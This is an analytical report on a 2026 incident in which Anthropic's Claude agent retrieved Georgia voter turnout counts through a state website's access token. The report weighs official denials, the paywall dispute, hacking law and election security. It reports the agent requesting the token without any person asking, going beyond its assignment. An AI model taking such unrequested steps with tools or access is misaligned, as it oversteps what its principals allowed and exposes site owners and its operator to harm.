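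Raffensperger's main argument was that Georgia would hold a record 20 risk-limiting audits after the election, covering all 14 congressional races and six statewide ones. In these audits, officials check by hand a random sample of paper ballots large enough that they would very probably discover a wrong result. "We're going to beat this thing to death with audits," he said.

None of the remarks 95.5 WSB quoted was about Claude. The audits would probably catch a false tally in those 20 races, whether a person or a program caused it, but they would not detect someone copying data, so they can't confirm what Claude took.

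The station also reported that, according to Anthropic, the counts included information about turnout in previous elections, which Fuchs had not mentioned. This makes it more likely that Claude retrieved counts of voters and not vote totals for candidates, despite the phrase "aggregate vote counts" in the Axios article. Claude also retrieved the data before early voting in the midterms began, which is consistent with this interpretation.

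### Monday's denials

The office's broadest denial came on Monday, when its spokesperson, Robert Sinners, told Wickert and Groves that Claude had accessed public information "just as anyone else in this country can". He said there had been no breach or hack, and no "unlawful or harmful tampering with voter information or election systems".

Fuchs had said only where the data came from and which system the bot had not entered. Sinners added that the office had no reason to change its website, implying that the site had worked as intended.

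Tech Times UK reported that the office also published a statement on Monday denying that Claude had bypassed a paywall. Tech Times UK quoted Raffensperger: "Accessing public information is not a hack, and pretending otherwise is reckless and dangerous."

Raffensperger was milder in WSB-TV's *Georgia Secretary of State says AI bot had no access* (2026), published at 6:15 pm. He said no "personalized information" had got out, "so elections are secure, go out and vote," citing Anthropic's report and his office's own checks. He also said some people had thought there was nothing there because the information was public. That may partly explain why the office had made no announcement, though he didn't give it as a reason.

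The reassurance combined separate claims about privacy and election security. Claude took no personal information, which is good news about privacy. That alone is not a reason to think the election was secure, because someone could falsify a vote count without seeing any personal data. The audits he had described that morning are a better reason to think it was secure.

### Governor Kemp

Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican who had been secretary of state for eight years, gave another reason when he emphasized that voting equipment is offline. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Gov. Kemp reasserts confidence in voting security after AI review* (2026), published at 5:32 pm on Monday, reported this and his strong confidence in the state's elections. The review in the headline was probably the investigation by the secretary of state's office.

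WGAU's *Gov. Kemp reassures Georgia voters after AI bot accesses public election data* (2026) quoted Kemp at more length on Tuesday morning. He said the voting machines are not connected to the internet, and that officials check them in a public process and seal them before the election. He referred reporters to Raffensperger for details of the incident.

Kemp's argument was about how Georgia protects its machines in general. It would have applied equally to a much more serious intrusion into the website, so it did not independently confirm what Claude had done. It also did not cover the registration system, which is online. For information about that system, the public had to rely on the secretary of state's office and Anthropic.

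### Why the word "hack" mattered

Officials had reason to worry about how the news would sound. In *How Brad Raffensperger is still defying Trump in 2026*, Groves (2026) described the people running Georgia's elections as on edge in September. President Trump had never admitted losing the state in 2020, and in January his administration had seized many Fulton County election records in an investigation into alleged irregularities. Raffensperger, who had refused to help overturn the 2020 result, was preparing for his last election as secretary of state.

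In these circumstances, a false report of a hack could have given people a new reason to reject the result, which makes Raffensperger's words "reckless and dangerous" easier to understand. The same circumstances gave his office a motive to play the incident down. His warning about the consequences was fair, but it doesn't show whether the word "hack" was accurate.

### Where Anthropic agreed

Anthropic's spokesperson made the same denials about the registration system, changes to voting records and individual voters' records. The company and state officials both confirmed that Claude had acted without human approval, 95.5 WSB reported.

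None of the Georgia officials mentioned the access token in the remarks quoted above, and they pointed to a free public page, whereas Anthropic had mentioned a fee. Sinners and Raffensperger rejected the word "hack", but the spokesperson neither used it nor objected to it in the quoted statements.

Curi and Isenstadt wrote that Claude accessed the data during a training run, which is part of making a model. But the spokesperson they quoted described a model already in use on a project, so "training run" was probably a mistake.

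### What "no foul play" covered

At 7:48 pm on Monday, Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026) appeared under a headline that continued "but officials say there was no foul play". Fuchs, Sinners, Raffensperger and Kemp did not use the phrase in the remarks quoted above, so it may be a headline writer's summary. It can mean at least four things, and the officials did not support all of them equally:

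| Claim | Who made it for Georgia | Stated basis | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reached no confidential data | Fuchs (registration system), Raffensperger (personal information) | Investigations by the office and Anthropic | Agreed |
| Claude altered nothing | Sinners | None in his quoted remarks | Agreed about voting records |
| Nothing unlawful happened | Sinners (tampering only) | The information was public | None in its quoted statements |
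| Nobody meant any harm | None of the four | None | Implied by its account of the project |

The first claim has the most support. The state and the company agreed, and Andy Green, the outside expert who examined the website, saw nothing to contradict them. Their agreement counts for less, though, because the office first heard about the retrieval from Anthropic and Raffensperger cited Anthropic's report as part of his evidence. The officials did not say in their quoted remarks whether they had checked the website's record of Claude's queries.

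Anthropic and the office also both had an interest in a harmless explanation, Anthropic to show that its model had done little damage and the office to show that it had protected voters' data. One reason to believe Anthropic anyway is that it reported the incident itself and included the unflattering detail about the token.

Sinners gave no separate evidence that Claude had altered nothing, but this claim needs less evidence because the Data Hub is a page for viewing statistics. The claim would be false only if Claude did something quite different from what both the state and Anthropic described.

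The third claim is weaker. Sinners used "unlawful" to describe tampering, so he ruled out unlawful changes to voter information or election systems but did not say that Claude obtained the data lawfully. Raffensperger came closer to saying so, but his principle that accessing public information is not a hack is too broad. If someone guessed an administrator's password and used it to download a county's public turnout total, most people would still call that a hack. Raffensperger's conclusion may well be right about Claude, but it depends on how Claude got the data as well as on whether the data was public.

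The office's opinion of the method carries some weight because the office owns the website. But prosecutors and courts decide whether anyone broke a criminal law.

"Foul play" usually suggests intent to harm, so many readers probably took the headline as a statement about intent. None of the four officials discussed intent in the remarks quoted above, and they were in a poor position to know it. The best evidence is Anthropic's account of the statistics project, which is believable because a company planning to misuse election data would be unlikely to report itself to the state. If true, the account clears the researcher of malice, but it doesn't show that Anthropic supervised the model carefully enough.

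### Reactions outside the state government

The critics whom Raw Story quoted on Monday morning mostly blamed the company. They were national commentators who had posted on X, not Georgia candidates or party officials.

Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary of Homeland Security, wrote that what the agent did would be a federal crime "if done by a human". Raw Story followed the Axios account. If Kayyem also relied on that account, and the office was right that there was no paywall to bypass, her argument is much weaker, because reading a free public page is not a crime.

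Lawprofblawg, an anonymous account run by a law professor, called for a criminal investigation into who had allowed Claude to retrieve the data. Holly Elmore, who leads the AI safety group PauseAI US, objected to holding the model responsible. "Actually Dario Amodei and the staff of Anthropic did this," she wrote. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.

Elmore has a point about responsibility. Anthropic built the model, chose the project and gave the model internet access, and a program can't answer to a court or compensate anyone. But "did this" could also suggest that the staff chose the step that caused the trouble, and Anthropic says nobody asked for the token. The stronger criticism is that the company should have foreseen that Claude might take such a step and either blocked it or made the model ask first. Anthropic conceded part of this when it added measures to block similar actions.

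Other comments were brief. Shermichael Singleton, a Republican strategist, asked what was going on at Anthropic. The journalist Mehdi Hasan was exasperated, and Alyssa Farah Griffin, a communications director in Trump's first White House, replied "Cool, cool." These posts show that the annoyance was not confined to one party, but they are too few to show much about how common it was.

Raw Story connected the alarm to an earlier warning from federal officials, who had told election officials to guard against AI-powered threats before the midterms. That warning concerned people using AI to interfere with an election, whereas nobody is known to have directed Claude at Georgia's elections. Still, readers who had heard the warning could easily have linked it to Claude's retrieval.

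Curi and Isenstadt criticized the state as well. They noted that the administration had previously faulted Anthropic for disclosing incidents inadequately, and concluded, "Now it's Georgia's turn."

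## The dispute over the paywall and over permission

The main factual dispute is whether Claude got past a paywall. On Sunday 25 October, Curi and Isenstadt reported that it had, citing Georgia officials and Anthropic. On Monday the secretary of state's office denied it and said that Anthropic agreed. One of these accounts must be wrong or badly worded, but nearly everything else the company and the state said about the data is consistent.

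### What each side said

| Speaker | Day | Source of the counts | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spokesperson | Sunday | A dashboard that Claude queried with an access token | The dashboard held information that normally costs money |
| Jordan Fuchs, deputy secretary of state | Sunday | The Data Hub | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's spokesperson | Monday | Not stated | Anyone can derive the counts from voter data that the state sells |
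| Secretary of state's office | Monday | The free Data Hub | Claude bypassed no paywall, and Anthropic had confirmed this |

Anthropic's two statements differ slightly. On Sunday the spokesperson said the dashboard contained "information normally available for a fee". In the statement that Wickert and Groves quoted on Monday, Anthropic said only that a buyer of the state's data could work out the counts. That would be true even if the counts were also free elsewhere, so the Monday statement is easier to reconcile with the office's account.

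Neither quotation contains the word "paywall". About twenty minutes after the Axios article, Reuters' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) cited an Anthropic statement as its source for the bypass, but the words it quoted from that statement were about the registration system and voting records. Reuters credited Axios with the story and may have taken the word from there. If Anthropic did use the word, it admitted on Sunday to a paywall bypass that, according to the office, it had denied by Monday.

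The reported denial is weakly sourced too. Tech Times UK reported the office's account of what Anthropic had said, so Anthropic's confirmation is third-hand. Scripps News reported on Monday evening that the office and Anthropic both denied the incident was a hack. That denial is narrower, because someone can avoid a fee without hacking anything.

Anthropic had mentioned a fee before the public connected the case with Georgia. Its report of 9 October described the relevant group of cases as involving data "gated by a token or a fee", which could include data that needed only a token. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) summarized one case more specifically, as querying a state agency's database "without paying its fee". Rijo wrote it on 10 October, two weeks before the dispute, so neither side could have shaped it to win the argument. If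 the case was Georgia's, as seems likely, the summary is decent evidence that Anthropic believed a fee applied. It is weaker evidence that a fee did apply, since the office knows better than Anthropic what it charges for.

### How the accounts could fit together

Georgia sells the voter list and publishes many totals from it for free. The Guardian reports that an old version of the website also gave visitors access tokens. If this is right, Claude could have used a token to get free counts from a page built on records that the state sells. That would have given Anthropic a reason to mention a fee and the office a reason to deny that there was a paywall.

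To load a chart of, say, turnout in Cobb County, a visitor's browser sends a request with its token, and the server returns the totals. A program can send the same requests without drawing the chart, and it may be able to request combinations that the page has no button for.

Such combinations could explain why one side spoke of a fee and the other of free data. Suppose a page shows a county's turnout by sex (two totals) and, separately, by age group (five totals). A table that combines sex and age has ten totals, and at least four of them would have to be known before the rest could be worked out from the seven on the page. Someone who wanted the full table would normally buy the voter files and count. If Claude got it by querying the dashboard directly, it used a free source to get counts that people usually pay for. This is only a possibility, as neither Anthropic nor the state has said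 that Claude requested such a table.

The known statements leave room for three versions of the facts:

- A free page: the site gave every visitor a token automatically, and the office meant the public to have the counts.
- An old page left running: the site still gave tokens to visitors, but the office had meant people to use a newer page or buy the data.
- A working paywall: the site reserved tokens for people who had paid, and Claude got one without paying.

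A working paywall is the least likely possibility. The office's known charge is for the voter list, which it emails about two weeks after an order. Buying the list requires no dashboard or token. A dashboard for paying customers would be a separate product, and neither side named one or gave a price in the statements reporters quoted.

It is harder to tell whether the free page or the old page answered Claude's queries. The office's account suggests the free page, while the Guardian's suggests the old one, especially as Anthropic reportedly regarded the tokens as a loophole. The office could settle the matter by saying which page it was and who was supposed to receive that page's tokens.

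In either case, "bypassed a paywall" is misleading because it suggests that Claude met a demand for payment and got around it. The evidence indicates that Claude obtained counts through a state website without paying, and that Anthropic thought the information normally cost money.

### Voter counts or vote counts?

Curi and Isenstadt called the data "aggregate vote counts", and Tech Times UK repeated the phrase. Reuters wrote "vote count data" in the headline and "voter counts" in the text.

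"Voter counts" is almost certainly right, because the voter files don't record who anyone voted for and the counts reportedly included past turnout. Georgia also posts candidates' vote totals for free, so it would be odd to describe those as normally available for a fee.

Nine days before an election, many readers would take "vote counts" to mean the midterm tally, which did not exist when Claude retrieved the data. Axios may have meant only turnout, which is loosely a count of votes because each voter casts one ballot.

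### What the researcher authorized

The Axios headline said Claude had accessed the data "without authorization", and the article began by saying it had done so "without human authorization". In context, the longer phrase means nobody at Anthropic told Claude to take the step. In the main federal hacking law, "without authorization" means without permission to use the computer, which normally comes from its owner. A reader who knew the legal phrase could easily have thought Axios was reporting a crime.

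The researcher had authorized Claude to pull public data from the agency's website. Permission to pursue a goal usually includes permission for the routine steps. American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, similarly lets an agent do what is necessary or incidental to the task, as the agent reasonably understands the other person's wishes. Claude is not an agent in that legal sense, but the rule is a sensible way to judge what it did.

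A researcher who wants the figures from a free chart would surely accept the use of the token that makes the chart load. Avoiding a fee is different because it could expose the company to a complaint, and because a person should decide whether to pay $485 for the voter list or do without the data. If Claude had reason to think the data cost money, it should have asked.

Anthropic listed the token request among its models' unintended actions, so it evidently thought Claude had gone beyond the assignment. The company is in a good position to judge because it has the record of what Claude did and can ask the researcher what the instructions meant.

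### What the state allowed

The office owns the website, and its spokesperson said Claude had used public information as anyone else could. WSB-TV similarly described the Data Hub as open to "people and systems".

The office made its statement after the retrieval, when it had reasons to play the incident down. Even if it didn't object afterwards, it may not have given permission beforehand. Evidence from before the retrieval would be more convincing, such as the site's terms of use, a notice on the page or the settings that determined who received a token. The officials cited none of these in the remarks reporters quoted. Still, the office built the hub to give the public free election statistics, which supports its claim that anyone was allowed to read them.

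The old page is the difficult case because an office that forgets to switch off a page has neither decided to let people use it nor told them to keep out. A visitor who receives a token from a government website would usually have no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Federal law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. Among other things, it makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet, and the information doesn't have to be secret. The Act does not define "without authorization", so the phrase's meaning depends largely on court decisions.

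The leading Supreme Court decision came from a Georgia case, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed him to use it only for police work. The court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the records were open to him whatever his motive. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a computer system. In a footnote, the court left open whether contracts and policies can count as gates, or only technical barriers such as passwords.

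*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) concerned web pages that were open to everyone. hiQ, a data analytics company, used bots to copy public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn told it to stop. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, concluded that a person probably does not act "without authorization" by viewing such pages. The decision is a limited guide for Georgia because it was a preliminary ruling, made before a trial, and courts in Georgia, which is in the Eleventh Circuit, don't have to follow it. hiQ later lost on a separate claim that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, so scraping can be unlawful even when it isn't hacking.

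The Eleventh Circuit has been stricter about bots in trade secret law. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), it held that using a bot to copy a large part of an insurance quotation database could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up individual quotes for free. Published state election totals are almost certainly not trade secrets, but the case shows that permission to look up records one at a time does not always extend to a program that collects them in bulk. The number of queries Claude made is not public.

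An older case resembles the token request more closely. In 2010 an AT&T server returned an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent the matching serial number. Two men used a program to guess the numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses. A jury convicted one of them, Andrew Auernheimer, of conspiring to violate the Act. The Third Circuit appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The court did not decide whether the access was authorized, but it noted that prosecutors had offered no evidence that the program got through a password or any other barrier in the code. Claude's conduct was milder because the site issued the token on request, so Claude didn't have to guess it, and because Claude obtained totals instead of personal details.

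Under *Van Buren*, a site that gives a token to everyone seems to have left its gate open. If the token is reserved for paying customers, the gate seems closed, and someone who tricked the site into issuing one could well break the law. Here an old page was still running, so the gate was open in practice even if the office had meant to close it. A prosecutor would have a weak case, because they would have to argue that the office's unexpressed intention mattered more than how its website worked.

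### Georgia's computer crime law

Georgia's statute, section 16-9-93 of the state code, requires more than access. A person commits computer theft by using a computer knowing that they have no authority to do so and intending to take someone else's property. Data counts as property, and a person can take it without depriving the owner of it. Unauthorized use is also a crime if the person intends to delete data, alter it or interfere with its use, as is knowingly examining others' personal data without authority. Each of these offences carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000.

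Only computer theft could apply, because aggregate counts are not personal data and both sides say Claude altered nothing. A person might be guilty of it if they knew that the state charged for the data and found a way to avoid paying, but not if they believed the page was free.

A far more serious retrieval of Georgia's voter data ended without federal charges. In 2016 the security researcher Logan Lamb downloaded the registration records of about 6.7 million voters from a server at Kennesaw State University, whose election centre then worked for the state. The files were open to anyone on the internet. Federal investigators concluded that Lamb had broken no federal law. In 2018 the Georgia legislature passed a bill that would have made unauthorized access a crime in itself, but Governor Nathan Deal vetoed it.

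The table applies both laws to a person who knowingly did what Claude did.

| | Free page | Old page left running | Working paywall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission from the state | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Federal offence | No | Probably not | Plausibly |
| Georgia offence | No | Probably not | Possibly, if the person knew about the fee |

### Would it have been a federal crime?

Juliette Kayyem claimed on X that this would be a federal crime "If done by a human". Raw Story's headline quoted only "Would be a federal crime", which could give the impression that Claude or Anthropic had committed one.

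Kayyem did not name a law in the quoted post, but very likely had the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in mind. The post's claim is plausible if the site had a working paywall, but probably wrong on the more likely versions of the facts. It was too confident a claim to make without knowing how the site issued its tokens.

Raffensperger's reply, that accessing public information is not a hack, is too broad as a rule. But publication is good evidence of permission, because an office that publishes figures for everyone normally allows everyone to open the page. If the agent took the data from a free page, his conclusion is correct.

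The state's view would also matter a great deal in practice. Prosecutors would have to prove that the access was unauthorized, and the secretary of state's office would be their natural witness. They would find it very hard to win if the website's owner testified that anyone in the country could have done the same.

The other obstacle is that the federal law punishes unauthorized access to a computer only if the access was intentional. Claude is not a legal person and can't be charged. The researcher asked for public data and, by Anthropic's account, did not ask for the token. A company can be criminally liable for what its employees do at work, but generally at least one employee must have had the necessary intent. The criminal investigation that Lawprofblawg called for would therefore have to find more than carelessness in supervising a model. Anthropic would be in a weaker position if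 it had learned that Claude was avoiding fees and let it continue.

Even if the paywall worked and an employee was guilty, the offence might be minor. Obtaining information this way is normally a misdemeanour, with up to one year in prison. It becomes a felony, with up to five years, if the information is worth more than $5,000 or the person acted for commercial advantage. The entire statewide voter list costs less than $500, but a prosecutor could still argue that a project inside an AI company served a commercial purpose.

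### Why a harmless action can still be a fault

Anthropic can be right that Claude should have behaved differently even if the state is right that Claude did it no harm. Any harm depended on what the token gave access to, but Claude's fault depends on what it had reason to believe when it requested the token.

Suppose an employee goes to a public building to collect leaflets and takes them from an unlocked room marked "staff only". The leaflets are free at the front desk, so nobody loses anything, but the employer would still object because the next unlocked room might contain personnel files.

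This concern is greater for an AI model, which can repeat the same habit on many websites. Suppose a model comes across 1,000 pages that issue tokens. On 990 of them, anyone can have a token, but the other 10 are supposed to reserve tokens for paying customers or staff. A model that always requests the token does nothing wrong 99% of the time, so a developer who looked only for damage might see none for months. Making the model ask a person every time would catch all ten cases, but it would also interrupt people 990 times for no reason. A good agent would look for signs of a restriction, such as a price or a login page, and ask when it found one.

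By that standard, Claude may not have been at fault. If the page was free and showed no sign of a fee, Claude did what any visitor's browser does. Anthropic's decision to list the case suggests there was some sign of a restriction, but the company gave few details. The record of Claude's reasoning might show whether it had read about a fee before it requested the token. If it had, it knowingly avoided a charge, which would be a fault even though the state lost at most $485.

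Anthropic has decided to be strict, and according to Rijo, it says its new tooling blocked every case in the October report. If the Georgia page was free, that tooling would stop Claude from doing something the state says anyone may do. The inconvenience would be small in a case like this one, since a researcher could open the page and copy the totals by hand.

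## Whether election security was affected

After an incident, security specialists usually ask whether anyone read something secret (confidentiality), whether anyone could change something (integrity) and whether people could still use the service (availability). Georgia officials spoke mostly about confidentiality, but the election depends more on integrity and availability.

### Did Claude read anything secret?

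The secretary of state's office, Anthropic and Andy Green of Kennesaw State University all concluded that nothing sensitive had leaked, but they had access to different evidence.

| Reviewer | Evidence within reach | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of state's office | The website's settings and any record of the queries it answered | Runs the website |
| Anthropic | The transcript of what Claude did and wrote | Built and ran the model |
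| Andy Green | The public pages | None apparent |

Green was the most independent of the three but had the least information. He told WSB-TV that voters' records had not been compromised and that nobody had altered their votes. If the counts came from an old version of the site, as the Guardian reported, Green may not have examined the right page. His statement about votes is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the website. Claude retrieved the data before 8 October, when no midterm votes had been counted.

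WSB-TV reported the conclusions of the other two reviews but not their methods. Together, the reviews could be strong evidence, because the website's log and Claude's transcript are separate records of the same event, kept by different organizations, and comparing them would reveal a mistake or omission in either one. Raffensperger did not mention a comparison on 26 October.

Even a basic log would settle the main worry, whether the agent copied the full voter list, because web servers normally record the size of each reply. The list has about 7.2 million rows, so at a modest 200 bytes per row, a full copy would be about 1.4 gigabytes. A table of turnout for 26,580 small groups, at 40 bytes each, would be about one megabyte.

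It is very likely, then, that Claude read nothing secret. The remaining doubt comes from missing detail. No evidence points the other way.

### Could it have changed anything?

The state and Anthropic said Claude altered nothing, and permission to query a dashboard normally lets a program read figures but not edit them. Green's review provides little evidence about changes to the data, since he was looking for exposed information.

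Even if Claude had changed a turnout figure on the hub, the office could have rebuilt the figure from the voter files. No vote would have changed, because votes do not pass through the hub.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described Georgia's voting equipment after the 2024 election. Voters at a polling place choose candidates on a touchscreen, which prints a paper ballot showing their choices as both a QR code and readable text. A scanner counts the votes from the QR code and keeps the ballot. Poll workers take the scanner's memory card to the county office, where a computer with no internet connection adds up the votes. Staff copy the totals to a removable drive and upload them to the public results page from another computer.

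Results therefore go from the voting equipment to the website, and the website has no connection back to the equipment.

| System | Online? | What a successful change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data Hub | Yes | Mislead people about registration or turnout |
| Results page | Yes | Mislead people about who is winning until officials correct it |
| Voter registration system | Yes | Cause delays and disputes when voters check in |
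| Touchscreens, scanners and county tally computers | No | Alter the count, unless officials check the paper |

### Kemp's point about offline equipment

Governor Kemp's assurance that voting machines are not connected to the internet fits the best technical evidence, including some from people who think the machines are unsafe. In June 2022 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned of flaws in the touchscreen model Georgia uses. To exploit them, an attacker would need physical access to a machine, access to the computer that prepares its files, or a way to alter those files before staff load them, none of which a public statistics page provides.

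Keeping the machines offline does not fully protect them, however. Staff use drives and cards to load files onto the machines before every election, and these can also carry malicious software. The inspections and seals that Kemp mentioned are meant to prevent this, so they matter as much as the lack of an internet connection.

His point also doesn't cover the online registration system, which supplies the lists that poll workers use to check voters in. The Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that most states protect their registration databases with measures such as network monitoring, regular backups and a second login step for every user. States also require fallback plans for polling places, such as paper lists of voters. These findings are national, so they make it likely, but not certain, that Georgia's system is reasonably well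 defended.

### What critics of Georgia's machines say

The best-known critic is J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. He examined a Georgia touchscreen as an expert for voters who were suing to make the state replace its machines. He found that someone with a few minutes alone with a machine could install software that changed the QR codes it printed. He also described how such software could spread to many machines from a county's election computer. His work led to the federal warning of 2022, in which the agency also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election.

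The machines' manufacturer commissioned a reply from the research organization MITRE, which judged the attacks impractical. MITRE assumed that officials strictly controlled physical access to the equipment. In January 2021, however, local officials in Coffee County let in a team working for allies of President Trump, and the team copied the county's election software. This badly weakens MITRE's assumption, though it doesn't prove that anyone has altered a vote.

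Judge Amy Totenberg dismissed the voters' lawsuit in 2025 because they had not shown the kind of personal injury that would let them sue. She did not rule that the state's machines were safe, and she wrote that the evidence had raised substantial concerns about the system's security.

Many critics want voters to mark paper ballots by hand. Their strongest argument is that a corrupted touchscreen could print the wrong name in both the QR code and the readable text, so a scanner and a human auditor would record the same wrong vote. Only the voter could catch the error, and voters often don't look. Halderman and colleagues ran a mock election in Michigan with machines that deliberately changed one vote on every ballot. Fewer than 7% of participants who weren't prompted to check their ballots reported the error to a poll worker.

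Raffensperger argues the opposite. The Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) reports a check of 1,111,856 ballot images from the 16 June runoff. The check confirmed the outcomes of all 91 contests, and every discrepancy involved a hand-marked ballot. This is decent evidence that people make stray or unclear marks, but much weaker evidence about the critics' worry, because a touchscreen that neatly printed the wrong name would produce no discrepancy.

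The legislature accepted one of the critics' complaints in 2024, when it set a July 2026 deadline to stop using QR codes to count votes. Voters cannot read the codes, so they cannot confirm what the scanner will count.

All of these concerns involve people with access to the machines or the computers that serve them. Reading totals on the Data Hub doesn't give anyone that access, so Claude's harmless retrieval is no reason to trust Georgia's touchscreens more or less than before.

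### The November audits

Officials could use the paper ballots to check the count whether or not the machines were secure. WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026) reported on 22 October that the state would raise the number of risk-limiting audits from two to 20. The secretary of state's office had known about Claude's retrieval of the data for two weeks, but the public had not yet heard about it. Officials later described the audits as routine and not a response to any specific concern.

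State employees began the work on 12 November by rolling 20 ten-sided dice, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). The dice produced a random number that determined which batches of ballots to examine. Rolling them after the election matters because a cheat who knew the selection in advance could tamper only with other batches.

County workers then counted the chosen ballots by hand. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) gave the results, which officials released on 18 November:

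- The audits covered 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots.
- Workers made 1,539,171 checks, each of one ballot for one contest.
- The hand count matched the reported results in 99.98% of those checks.

A match of 99.98% leaves about 300 differences, which officials attributed to ordinary hand-counting mistakes. If someone had changed 2% of the votes evenly across the same ballots, there would have been about 31,000 differences.

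The audits used a risk limit of 5%, so if the announced winner of an audited race had really lost, the audit would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing the error. The limit does not mean that each result had a 5% chance of being wrong.

VotingWorks, a nonpartisan nonprofit, ran the audits for the secretary of state's office, so the audits were not fully independent of the state. But an organizer would find it hard to fake a result without being noticed, because workers in many counties handle the paper ballots and dice rolls determine which batches are checked.

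The audits gave very good statistical evidence that the machines had counted the paper correctly in 20 races, but Raffensperger overstated the outcome when he called it "hard, mathematical proof that their vote is secure." The audits did not cover the state House contests, where control changed hands, although the same machines counted those votes. They also could not detect a touchscreen that had printed the wrong choice in readable text.

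### Was any service disrupted?

System availability got the least attention in October. The reviews WSB-TV described were about sensitive information, and neither the state nor Anthropic mentioned a slowdown or outage in the statements reporters quoted.

A program can unintentionally disrupt a website by sending requests faster than the server can answer them. The number of queries Claude sent isn't public, so outsiders can't rule out a brief slowdown. A slowdown is unlikely, though, because a statistics project needs each figure only once and a public dashboard has to handle many visitors at once.

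In October 2024, attackers tried to disrupt the page where Georgia voters request absentee ballots by flooding it with traffic from hundreds of thousands of internet addresses. State officials said the page slowed briefly but stayed up. An outage of that page could have stopped someone from getting a ballot before the deadline. If the Data Hub went down for a day, it would inconvenience journalists and campaigns, but voting would continue.

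Voting went ahead on a large scale. 95.5 WSB reported record early turnout on 26 October, and roughly 1.3 million people voted on election day, according to AJC's *Georgia Election Day 2026* (2026). These figures are not evidence of whether a statistics page was slow in September.

### Two earlier incidents

In October 2015 the secretary of state's office, then under Kemp, mistakenly sent compact discs containing the Social Security numbers and birth dates of more than six million voters to twelve organizations that regularly received the voter list. Officials noticed a month later (Torres, 2015, *Journalism group wants records released in Georgia data breach*). Kemp said that all the discs had been recovered or destroyed and that nobody had passed the data on, and he offered voters a year of free credit monitoring.

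The office blamed the release on a programmer, Gary Cooley, and fired him. Cooley described a longer chain of mistakes involving the office and an outside contractor. The office refused to release its investigators' notes on how the organizations had handled the discs, over the objections of a journalists' group.

The 2015 release was far worse for privacy than Claude's retrieval. It gave a dozen outside groups the data most useful for identity theft, whereas Claude took totals that named nobody. The release resulted from an error in a routine mailing and involved no AI or intruder.

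The 2015 case also shows why the claim that nobody entered the registration system offers little reassurance. Kemp made the same claim then, and it may well have been true, but six million Social Security numbers had still been released. In 2026, the assurance about what the data contained matters more.

Disclosure in 2015 took five days, compared with 17 in 2026, but was not voluntary. Kemp said he learned of the release on 13 November and acknowledged it on 18 November, after two voters had sued, according to AJC's *Voter security timeline for Georgia* (2018). Voters in 2015 also had far more need to know, because they could watch their bank accounts or freeze their credit, while voters in 2026 could do nothing comparable about a table of turnout figures.

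The second incident was a false alarm. It began when a computing expert warned that a flaw in the state's voter pages might let anyone see other people's registration details. On 4 November 2018, two days before an election in which Kemp was the Republican candidate for governor, his office said it was investigating the Georgia Democratic Party over an alleged attempt to hack the registration system. The office presented no evidence linking the party to an attempt, and the party called the accusation "100 percent false" and an abuse of power. State investigators later found no evidence of a hack by the Democrats, and the attorney general's office closed the case in 2020.

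In 2018, Kemp's office accused its opponents of hacking on almost no evidence. Eight years later, Raffensperger's office had a fair amount of evidence when it denied a hack, but it issued the denial only after reporters had the story. The 2018 case supports Raffensperger's view that using the word "hack" carelessly just before an election is dangerous. It also suggests why some Georgians might doubt the office's account.

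### Headlines and public trust

An incident can make people doubt an election's security even when the election remains secure. Most readers saw a headline and perhaps a sentence or two, and the headlines on 25 and 26 October gave very different impressions.

Curi and Isenstadt's headline described Claude as bypassing a paywall to reach "Georgia voter data without authorization". Compton's, published the same evening, called the data "publicly available". The Scripps News headline used both "voter data" and "no foul play". A reader could reasonably have concluded from the first that an AI had stolen personal records, and from the second that little had happened. All three used "voter data", and none mentioned that the data consisted of totals, though "turnout totals" would have taken no more room.

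The subheading on Wickert and Groves' article was better because it said that nobody had accessed individual voting records. They also mentioned a new poll in which majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in Georgia favoured more regulation of AI. A story about an AI going further than anyone had asked was likely to worry people in both parties, whatever data it took.

The news doesn't seem to have frightened many Georgians away from the polls on election day. In the 2026 midterm, 1.3 million people voted on election day alone, compared with about 1.5 million who voted by mail or on election day in the 2024 presidential election. Turnout is poor evidence about trust, however, since people often vote in elections they have doubts about.

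The retrieval would also be a weak basis for disputing the results. It happened before the count, it involved a system with no connection to the machines, and officials later checked more than a million paper ballots by hand. However, people could still believe such an argument, since the 2018 accusation spread without any evidence.

The election results made it harder to suspect that the office of Raffensperger, a Republican, had hidden interference for partisan gain, because hiding it would have benefited the other party. Democrats won every statewide constitutional office and took control of the state House, Focal News reported, and Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, won re-election. Raffensperger certified the results on Friday 20 November, which made Keisha Lance Bottoms's victory in the governor's race official, Tagami (2026) reported in *It's official*.

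When he announced the certification, Raffensperger cited the audits, as he had the morning after the news about Claude broke. The Statesboro Herald's *It's official* (2026) reports that he also certified the election of his successor, Penny Brown Reynolds, a Democrat. Reynolds takes office in January and will then be responsible for the website, including any record it kept of Claude's queries.
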